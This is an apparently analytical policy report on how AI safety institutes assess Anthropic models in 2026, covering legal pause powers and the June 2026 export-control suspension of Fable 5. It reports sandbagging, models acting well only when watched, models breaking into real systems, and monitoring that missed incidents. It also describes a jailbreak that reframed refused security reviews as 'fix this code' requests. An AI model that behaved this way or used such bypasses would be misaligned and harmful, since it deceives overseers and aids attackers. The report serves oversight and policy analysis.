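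In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version put the company's central estimate of the speedup just below two and called a higher figure plausible. The evaluation group METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the doubling threshold, while Cotra, who works at METR, thought it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

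A developer can also change its own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The changes may have been improvements, but if an institute adopted a company's thresholds, the company could change what would trigger a pause.

A test can also stop tracking the danger. Once the best models get nearly every question right, the test is saturated and can't register further gains. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had reached this point by August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. One alternative is to ask staff how much a model helps them, but when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report in May, it found that the company's staff survey had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic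 had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. The second problem, called under-elicitation, is hard to rule out on a short schedule. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to check Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release, and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Someone who stole the weights would have months to work with the model, and the developer's own staff have far more computing power to spend on each problem. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the difference between companies' use and the public's at something like 10,000 times.

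An institute can allow for later gains by setting a margin below the danger threshold. If the threshold is 60% and earlier models gained 15 points on the test after months of outside effort, a score of 45% in the first week is already worrying. The developer will reply that its model has not crossed the threshold. The institute will need past data to defend the margin, which is another reason to test every model on the same tasks.

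More effort doesn't necessarily help if the model recognises the test. It might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only while it thinks someone is watching. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Reasoning traces can reveal this behaviour, but they are weaker evidence if training has rewarded the model for how its reasoning looks. Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of grading "quite a lot", according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

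A model with a dangerous ability may be safe to release if its safeguards work, but safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed in August that a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests, had a gap for eleven months, and the company retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, as ai.rud.is noted.

Monitoring can also miss incidents. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases where its models had reached the open internet and broken into real systems, and it reported three incidents. The search had overlooked a batch of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company found a fourth incident in August while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An institute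 that saw only what the company first reported would also have missed the fourth incident.

### How often an alarm would be wrong

Nobody knows the error rates of a test for catastrophic danger, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose 5% of new models cross the danger threshold, and the institute's test catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 releases, the test flags 40 of the 50 dangerous models and 95 of the 950 safe ones. A flagged model therefore has about a 30% chance (40 in 135) of being dangerous.

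Over 20 releases, which five or six busy developers could easily produce in a year, the institute should expect about 0.8 true alarms and 1.9 false ones. It should also expect 0.2 misses. These figures depend heavily on the base rate, the share of releases that are dangerous to begin with:

| Base rate | Chance that an alarm is real | True alarms in 20 releases | False alarms in 20 releases | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
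|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2% |
| 5% | 30% | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1% |
| 20% | 67% | 3.2 | 1.6 | 5% |
| 50% | 89% | 8.0 | 1.0 | 18% |

The test is equally accurate in every row. An alarm is usually false at a base rate of 1% and nearly always correct at 50%, but at 50% a clean result is not very reassuring. The base rate probably rises as models get stronger, so an institute has to keep updating its estimate. That estimate is also a matter of opinion, so an official who assumes 20% and a company that assumes 1% can agree about everything the test showed and still disagree about whether to stop.

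The institute could require a higher score before raising the alarm. Suppose the test then caught only half of the dangerous models but wrongly flagged just 2% of the rest. If 5% of models were dangerous, 57% of alarms would be real. Alternatively, the institute could keep the original threshold and require a second positive result from an equally good test. This would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 30% to 77% if the two tests made independent mistakes, which is unlikely if two institutes use similar tasks.

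Whether a 30% chance is enough depends on what the pause costs and what it prevents. If *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *C* the cost of the pause and *H* the harm it would prevent if the danger is real, the pause is worth it when *pH* > *C*. At 30%, *H* has to be more than about 3.3 times *C*. Delaying one release by two weeks would very likely meet that standard if the model might help someone make a pathogen. Halting every training run in the country for six months would cost vastly more, and the same evidence might not justify it.

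*H* includes only the harm that the pause would prevent. If developers would resume after six months with the same models and safeguards, the pause would mostly delay the harm, and *H* may be small even when the danger is enormous. A pause is therefore easier to justify when it comes with a plan to fix something.

### What METR could establish inside Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic in October and November 2026 give some idea of how reliable a finding would be in practice. METR is a nonprofit with no power over the company, but it saw more of Anthropic's internal data than NIST or UK AISI has publicly described seeing at any developer.

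**The October review** dealt with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's August report had put the risk of catastrophic harm from this at "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Its argument has eight main claims. One is that severe hidden misalignment running all through a model is very unlikely, and Anthropic gives four supporting reasons:

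- its experience with earlier models
- its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour
- the particular training that the new models received
- its direct tests of their alignment

Anthropic says that each reason alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely". Together, the reasons can support "very unlikely" if they would not all fail from the same cause. But if the company's methods can't detect a well-hidden problem, both the earlier models and the new ones would look fine.

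METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that a higher risk would have shown up. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

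The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but not whether the evidence was accurate. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text, but did neither.

The November assessment was much more thorough. METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

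The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called that figure substantially uncertain.

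Cotra argues that a doubling implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity, because their work is only one input to progress, alongside computing power, and each new improvement is harder to find than the last. She roughly estimates that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, though she says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

The acceleration is easier to see when the scores include unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump when Mythos arrived. An institute that sees models only near their release would probably have noticed the acceleration late.

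But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. And benchmark tasks mostly have clear answers, so the speed-up on messier real work could be smaller.

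According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Even people who saw the evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

METR published a companion review the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives. Crossing one calls for closer investigation and preparation, but is by itself a poor reason to halt an industry.

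Although none of this amounts to a finding that Anthropic's models were too dangerous, the reviews together are less reassuring than either "low" rating alone. If the risk was low in July mainly because the models were limited, and their abilities are now growing twice as fast as before, that reassurance will not last long.

Some critics doubt that METR can judge Anthropic at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at will. Anthropic could not do that to a government institute with a legal right of entry, and such an institute might also have fewer social ties to AI companies.

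The institute would still have a problem with secrecy. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers go faster. In an industry-wide pause, those same developers would have to stop. The institute might have to tell OpenAI and Google to halt their work because of evidence from inside Anthropic that the institute could not show them. Independent experts could inspect the evidence in confidence and vouch for it, but their word is unlikely to satisfy a company that is losing billions.

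### Who has to prove what

The evidence will rarely be decisive, so the default rule matters a great deal. Under one possible rule, developers may continue until someone demonstrates a danger. The best argument for this rule is that no test can prove a model harmless, while a mistaken pause is certain to do a lot of damage, including delaying medicines and other useful products. A body that can stop an industry on suspicion could also misuse that power, or raise so many false alarms that people ignore it.

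One objection to requiring a demonstration of danger before a pause is that it may come too late. A model that has copied itself onto outside servers, or helped someone release a pathogen, has already caused the danger that the pause was meant to prevent. The requirement also gives developers a reason not to look for problems, because those that don't look can continue for longer.

The opposing position is that developers may continue only after they demonstrate safety. The best argument for it is that the developer should have to prove safety because it has the model, the records and the money to study them. The developer also collects any profits, even though everyone would share any harm.

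However, it isn't clear that any developer could meet the standard. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, as Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), and companies may have trained their models to do well on the alignment tests that exist. Written arguments that a model is safe are also new. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for such arguments only in October 2025. Ten months later, Anthropic's second full report ran to 186 pages, and METR still found it inadequate. A strict rule of demonstrated safety would therefore require Anthropic, and presumably every other developer, to stop now, with no agreed test for starting again. Some supporters of the rule would consider that the right outcome.

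Developers are unlikely to take on this burden voluntarily. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping a unilateral commitment from the third version of its safety policy. The company had committed to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company has reason to want that flexibility when its rivals have made no such commitment.

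A workable rule could require the institute to show that a model is dangerous until the model crosses the early-warning threshold, and then require the developer to show that its safeguards are adequate for whatever it wants to do next. The standard for imposing a short delay to a release would be lower than for halting training. This rule would spare the developers of most models an impossible demand for proof. Its weak point is the early-warning test, because the burden of proof stays with the institute if that test misses a dangerous model.

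### From one model to the whole industry

A dangerous test result for one company's model is a reason to stop that model. It justifies stopping other developers only if tests show that their models are near the same threshold, or if there is good reason to presume so. Otherwise the institute would be stopping companies whose models may be a year away from the danger. The US order of June 2026 stopped two Anthropic models and no others, so it was natural to compare their abilities with those of rival models.

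The presumption is stronger for some dangers than for others. Abilities spread quickly because developers use similar methods and hire one another's staff. If one model can take over a corporate network, others will probably be able to within months. Bad behaviour may depend more on how a particular company trains its models. In UK AISI's July test, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Results like these are a stronger reason to act against Mythos 5 and run more tests on GPT-5.6 Sol than to stop every developer.

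The speed-up in AI research is an awkward case because it may differ between developers. METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 times for Anthropic's models to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. That could mean that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. METR says it could also mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. An institute could not presume from the Anthropic figure that every developer had doubled its pace, so it would need internal data from each of them.

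A finding about one developer should still change how the institute interprets its tests of the others. Suppose each rival had a 5% chance of being over the threshold before the finding, and the institute raises that to 40% afterwards because the models are so alike. With the same illustrative test as before, a rival that tests positive now has an 84% chance of being over the threshold. A rival that tests negative still has a 13% chance, more than twice the original 5%. The institute could reasonably include the first rival in the pause and let the second continue while it runs more tests.

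METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a precedent for examining several developers at once. This pilot assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a single month. All four companies took part voluntarily, so the pilot doesn't show what would happen if a company expected a bad result.

A pause should arguably also cover rivals that are somewhat behind. If only the leader stops, the next company may reach the same threshold a few months later, and the public will have gained very little. The institute could recommend that no company train or release a model above a stated level of ability. A developer that is a year behind could then keep working until it approached that level. This would disrupt less work than halting everyone at once, but it works only if the institute can tell during training how capable a model is becoming.

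## Turning a finding into an order: emergency powers of the US executive

CAISI can report that a model has crossed a danger threshold, but another official would have to order the developer to stop. Congress has never passed a law for pausing AI development, so that official would have to use one written for another purpose. The four main candidates are export controls, emergency economic powers, the Defense Production Act and government purchasing rules. The executive could probably use these to cut off foreigners' access to a model within a day or two, but none of them clearly lets it stop an American company from training a model in the United States.

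### From CAISI to a signature

CAISI belongs to NIST, whose director answers to the Commerce Secretary. So does the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. One cabinet member therefore oversees both the testers and the officials who could act on their results fastest. The government can act on a finding within about a day. *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, by keepingpacenews, reports that in June 2026 Amazon told senior officials about its jailbreak on a Thursday evening, and Commerce's letter reached Anthropic by the following evening.

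The broader powers belong to the president. Only he can declare the national emergency that the economic powers require. He has delegated much of his authority under the Defense Production Act to department heads, but they would be very unlikely to halt an industry without asking him. Neither he nor the Commerce Secretary is required to act on a CAISI finding, or even to reply to it.

### Export controls

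The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this by publishing a rule, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes the requirement immediately and without public consultation. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Commerce then used one against the two Anthropic models in June.

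Commerce has to meet very few conditions before it can send a letter. For the June order, it relied partly on a provision for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). The provision sets no danger threshold and requires no test. BIS could also send letters to every frontier developer on the same evening, so the controls could cover the whole American industry.

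However, this power covers only exports. Sending a model's weights abroad is clearly an export. Under the deemed-export rule, so is releasing them inside the United States to someone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. The rule gives Commerce some control over training, because a developer would have to take many of its foreign researchers off the model. Losing them would slow the work without forbidding it, and Rozenshtein points out that the excluded staff might include the people needed to fix the problem.

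Ordinary customers receive a model's answers but not its weights, and it is doubtful that giving them this access is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably isn't. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and said in 2016 that "potential access" to a technology does not amount to releasing it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

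The government could reply that access gives away part of the technology, because a foreign company can question a model millions of times and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay counters that the same rules exempt finished software from the deemed-export rule, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The government could also argue that particular answers are exports, for example if they contain information needed to build a controlled cyberweapon. That theory seems more promising to me as law, but it would justify blocking dangerous answers, and a ban on all foreign use goes much further.

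Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the cautious case for the government, that it should stop the possible export first and settle the technical merits later. No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal judge on 23 June to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026), but dropped the suit once access returned.

Export controls also have a gap for open models. The rules exempt widely disseminated software, so a developer that has already published its weights has a good argument that it needs no licence.

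### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 applies when the president declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The president can then block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and a single order could bind every developer.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court limited these powers. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), it rejected, by six votes to three, the president's claim that he could impose tariffs because IEEPA lets him "regulate" imports. The ruling still leaves room for a pause. IEEPA lists nine actions that the president can take, and tariffs are not among them, as Supreme Court Case Tracker's *Learning Resources v. Trump* notes. But the list does include "prevent" and "prohibit", and an order to stop selling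 a model to foreigners is a prohibition.

A pause in domestic training is much harder to fit into the statute. An American company that trains a model in Texas is not obviously dealing in foreign property. Government lawyers could point to the company's foreign shareholders, but if that were enough, the president could direct most large American companies. A court might well apply the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic or political importance. The six justices in the tariff case agreed about the text but split over the doctrine, so it is hard to predict how much the doctrine would affect a ruling.

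Free speech is another obstacle. Congress has barred the president from using IEEPA to control "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. In August 2020 President Trump issued orders under this law against the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat. Federal judges blocked the bans in September, shortly before they were to take effect. President Biden revoked the orders in June 2021 and the challengers dropped their cases, according to Thompson Hine's *TikTok and WeChat National Security Cases Are Dismissed* (2021).

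The tariffs lasted far longer. Lower courts ruled against them in May 2025 but suspended those rulings during the appeals, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court's decision (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A pause that a court eventually found unlawful could also run for months.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War, to make sure industry could supply the military. Under the act, the president can require companies to fill government orders first. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he considers necessary for national defence.

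That second power is the only candidate whose wording plausibly covers training. Chips are materials and data centres are facilities, so in theory one order could allocate every large cluster in the country to uses other than training frontier models. The president would need to judge this necessary for national defence. To control the general civilian distribution of a material, he must also find that it is scarce, critical and not otherwise obtainable for defence without serious disruption.

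Courts would probably be sceptical. Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) notes that the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. He thinks the major questions doctrine would weigh against ambitious uses of the Act, although Congress plainly authorised some compulsion. An order that left chips idle would also use a law about production to prevent it. The Trump administration has been using the Act in the ordinary way, to support production. In October 2026 it put $42 million towards a gas pipeline, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

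A more cautious approach would be to buy computing time for urgent safety tests and require developers to serve the government first. This would displace some training, but the government would have to pay for it. At an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day, which would use up CAISI's annual funding in just over two days.

The Act also lets the government demand information. President Biden used that power in 2023 to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests, under an order that President Trump later rescinded. A similar demand wouldn't stop any developer, but officials could use it to learn within days which others were close to the threshold.

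Most of these powers expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends them again. A stopgap funding law set that date (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). When the powers lapsed in autumn 2025, agencies could not issue new priority contracts, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. A pending bill would extend the Defense Production Act by five years (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*).

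Disobeying a DPA order is a crime, so a developer ordered to stop training would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. Rozenshtein says courts can sometimes grant one within days.

### Supply-chain designations

The government can also refuse to buy from a company. Two statutes let officials exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk", broadly the risk that someone will sabotage or manipulate what the government buys. The Pentagon used both against Anthropic in early 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

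Anthropic challenged both designations in court on 9 March. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked one on 26 March, effective 2 April, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The appeals court upheld that designation on 25 September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to Krumins's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

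A designation is a poor way to impose a pause. It applies to one supplier at a time and affects only government work, including some work by contractors. The supplier can still train models, use them internally and sell them to other customers. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June while one of the designations was in force. A CAISI finding of a dangerous ability also might not meet the legal definition, which concerns the risk of sabotage.

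### What a CAISI finding adds in court

A finding cannot give the president a power that Congress has withheld. If remote access to a model isn't an export, the export rules don't cover it, however dangerous the model is. But good evidence makes it easier for officials to defend using the powers they do have.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can strike down an agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency ignored important evidence or failed to explain its reasoning. The export control law exempts Commerce's decisions from this kind of review. A developer would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. The quality of the record can still matter to those arguments.

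One reason is that the government's motive may be in doubt. In March, Judge Lin said the government seemed to be punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and in August she ruled that the punishment was illegal (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*). A government accused of retaliation would be in a better position if CAISI had set the threshold before any dispute began and had given rival models the same test.

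The finding would also help justify an order's scope. In June Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, but it cut off foreign nationals of all countries and did not identify in its letter the military-intelligence uses it feared. A CAISI report could have described what the model enabled, who was likely to exploit it and why a narrower restriction would fail. Such a report would also be evidence of harm to the public, which a judge weighs against harm to the company when deciding whether to suspend an order immediately.

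The Constitution generally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government penalises it, though an emergency can justify acting first. CAISI could show the developer its draft results and give it a day to reply. That would add little delay and might catch a mistake.

An honest record can also weaken the government's case. Anthropic said in June that other public models could find the same software flaws. If CAISI had tested those models and agreed, an order against Anthropic alone would have been harder to defend.

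### A finding on a Monday

Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026, CAISI reports that Company A's newest model can take over well-defended corporate networks. The model is already on sale, and it scored above a threshold CAISI set in the spring. Company B has an unreleased model that scored almost as high. CAISI has no recent results for the three other American frontier developers.

The government could issue several orders that week, with very different chances of surviving in court:

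| Order | Against whom | What it leaves running | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies stop using the model | Company A | All training, and all use outside government | Strong |
| Export letter covering the weights | A and B, possibly all five | Sales to customers, and training by US staff | Fairly strong |
| Export letter covering foreign users' access | A, and B if it releases its model | All training, and service to US users | Contested |
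| IEEPA order against foreign dealings | All five | Training, internal use and sales within the US | Contested |
| DPA demand for information | All five | Everything | Fairly strong |
| DPA allocation of chips away from training | All five | Existing models | Weak |

The export letters could go out by Tuesday evening. CAISI's results would support the letters to A and B, but those to the other three would rest on a presumption that their models were similar. The DPA demand would have to go out by Friday, when the Act's main powers expire.

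The letter on foreign access might have a wider effect than it legally requires. Anthropic took its models offline for everyone in June because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka pointed out that a company that recorded its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans. Developers have had six months to learn from this, so a second letter might not interrupt service to Americans.

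By the end of the week, Company A's model might be unavailable abroad and perhaps at home. Company B's American staff could still use its model internally, and all five companies could keep training. If a developer sued on Wednesday, a judge might suspend the weaker orders within days or leave them in place for months.

The president could also announce, without relying on a statute, that all frontier training must stop. President Truman tried something similar in April 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A judge ruled against him three weeks later, and in June the Supreme Court agreed that he had no such power.

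The president would probably do better to ask the developers to stop. Most of them want the government's goodwill, and a CAISI finding might persuade those that would pause if their rivals did. The DPA could help with the competition-law problem. One section, which does not expire, lets him sponsor agreements between competitors and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. The government used it for medical supplies in 2020, but that agreement took months to set up, so in the first week each company would have to decide for itself whether to stop training.

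## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control letter about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and by that night nobody could use them. The public went without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. The administration had never ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model before, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. CAISI seems to have had little part in the decision to cut off access, but more in the decision to restore it.

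### Testing before the release on 9 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and went only to vetted organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that looked for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company thought Mythos-class models were too risky for general release without such safeguards, so the case for selling Fable 5 depended heavily on the classifiers.

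UK AISI tested the model's abilities and safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes the findings. The institute judged Mythos 5 capable of attacking small corporate networks with weak security once it was inside them. Within a few hours of getting access to Fable 5's safeguards, testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a long one. UK AISI called these interim results from a "compressed testing window" and was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

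American officials also had advance notice. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source close to the company, that Anthropic told the government several times about the planned release and met no objection. Dawn reported that a person close to Anthropic made a stronger claim to Reuters, saying the government had approved the release. Both claims come from Anthropic's side.

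It is unclear whether CAISI tested Fable 5 before the release. Anthropic says it worked with "the US government" to attack the safeguards, but doesn't say which agency. Four section titles in the system card name UK AISI, and none name CAISI. This omission is only weak evidence that CAISI wasn't involved, because officials had reportedly just told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations.

### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

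Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read their paper, describes the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security issues, but when they asked it to "fix this code" instead, it did. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps. Anthropic says that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

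Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House on Thursday 11 June, according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, which makes the warning more credible than one from a pure competitor. A person familiar with the discussions said Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials.

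Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other senior officials met on Friday morning. A White House official told Politico that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then joined three calls with members of the administration. He argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, but didn't commit to withdrawing the model.

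A senior White House official said the administration turned to export controls on Anthropic only after "begging them for hours to work with us". People close to the company say there was no begging, only a 1 p.m. call that gave it 90 minutes to take the models down and didn't include any details of the threat.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

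Politico names eight officials who joined the meeting or the calls, including Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls. None of the eight is from CAISI, and neither Politico nor Axios mentions the centre. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who was on the calls and signed off on the order, could have consulted CAISI privately, but nobody seems to have told reporters that he did. Officials described only one technical review, which was the NSA's.

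### What each side thought the danger was

Lutnick's letter justified the order by citing the fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The government may also have had another reason. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* reports that, according to Semafor's unnamed sources, the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though the basis for the suspicion was unclear. If the group had used it, that was a far better reason to act quickly than anything in Amazon's paper.

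Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official also blamed the company's response for the controls. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of his company's technology to those of a nuclear bomb, and they were baffled that he wouldn't switch it off over a known flaw.

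A company's attitude is a bad basis for a stop order, because the government could treat two companies with equally dangerous models differently just because one chief executive was more agreeable. Attitude does affect the risk somewhat, since a company that dismisses a flaw will probably take longer to fix it.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed nothing special. In its own tests, weaker models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Moussouris agreed that the paper should never have triggered an export control. She isn't wholly independent, because Anthropic had given her the paper, but she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and had no obvious reason to embarrass the department.

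On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions. Two days later, AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026) reported the number as more than 100. The signatories argued that the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. Moussouris, a signatory, acknowledged that colleagues who shared her view hadn't yet read the paper. The letter is therefore better evidence of what defenders stood to lose than of what the jailbreak had exposed.

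In much of the argument, the administration and Anthropic were comparing different things. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell below Mythos's level of capability, which is a comparison of what the models can do without their safeguards. Anthropic was comparing what Amazon had got the models to produce. Both comparisons can be right, in which case the disagreement is about whether a small failure of the safeguards is a sign of a larger one.

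Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, so that a minor jailbreak would reach only this safety margin. It argued, reasonably, that Amazon's result fell within it. UK AISI's interim results are more direct evidence of whether someone could get past the margin, and they look more worrying to me than Amazon's. On 12 June Anthropic said that every jailbreak disclosed to it was benign or a minor finding with no "Mythos-specific uplift". That description fits Amazon's paper better than it fits a jailbreak that sometimes got the model through several malicious steps.

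UK AISI's findings had been public in the system card since 9 June, but none of the officials quoted in these stories cites them. As far as outsiders can tell, a phone call from a company prompted the order, not the government institute's stronger evidence.

The jailbreak alone also makes the order's scope hard to explain. Vetted users of Mythos 5 could already use it without its cyber safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. Including Mythos 5 makes more sense if the government had come to doubt that any foreigner should have the model.

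### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on Monday 15 June, and Cairncross joined them. Over the next two weeks, the company trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. According to Paubox, CAISI tested the classifier before Anthropic deployed it. This is the only stage where CAISI clearly took part.

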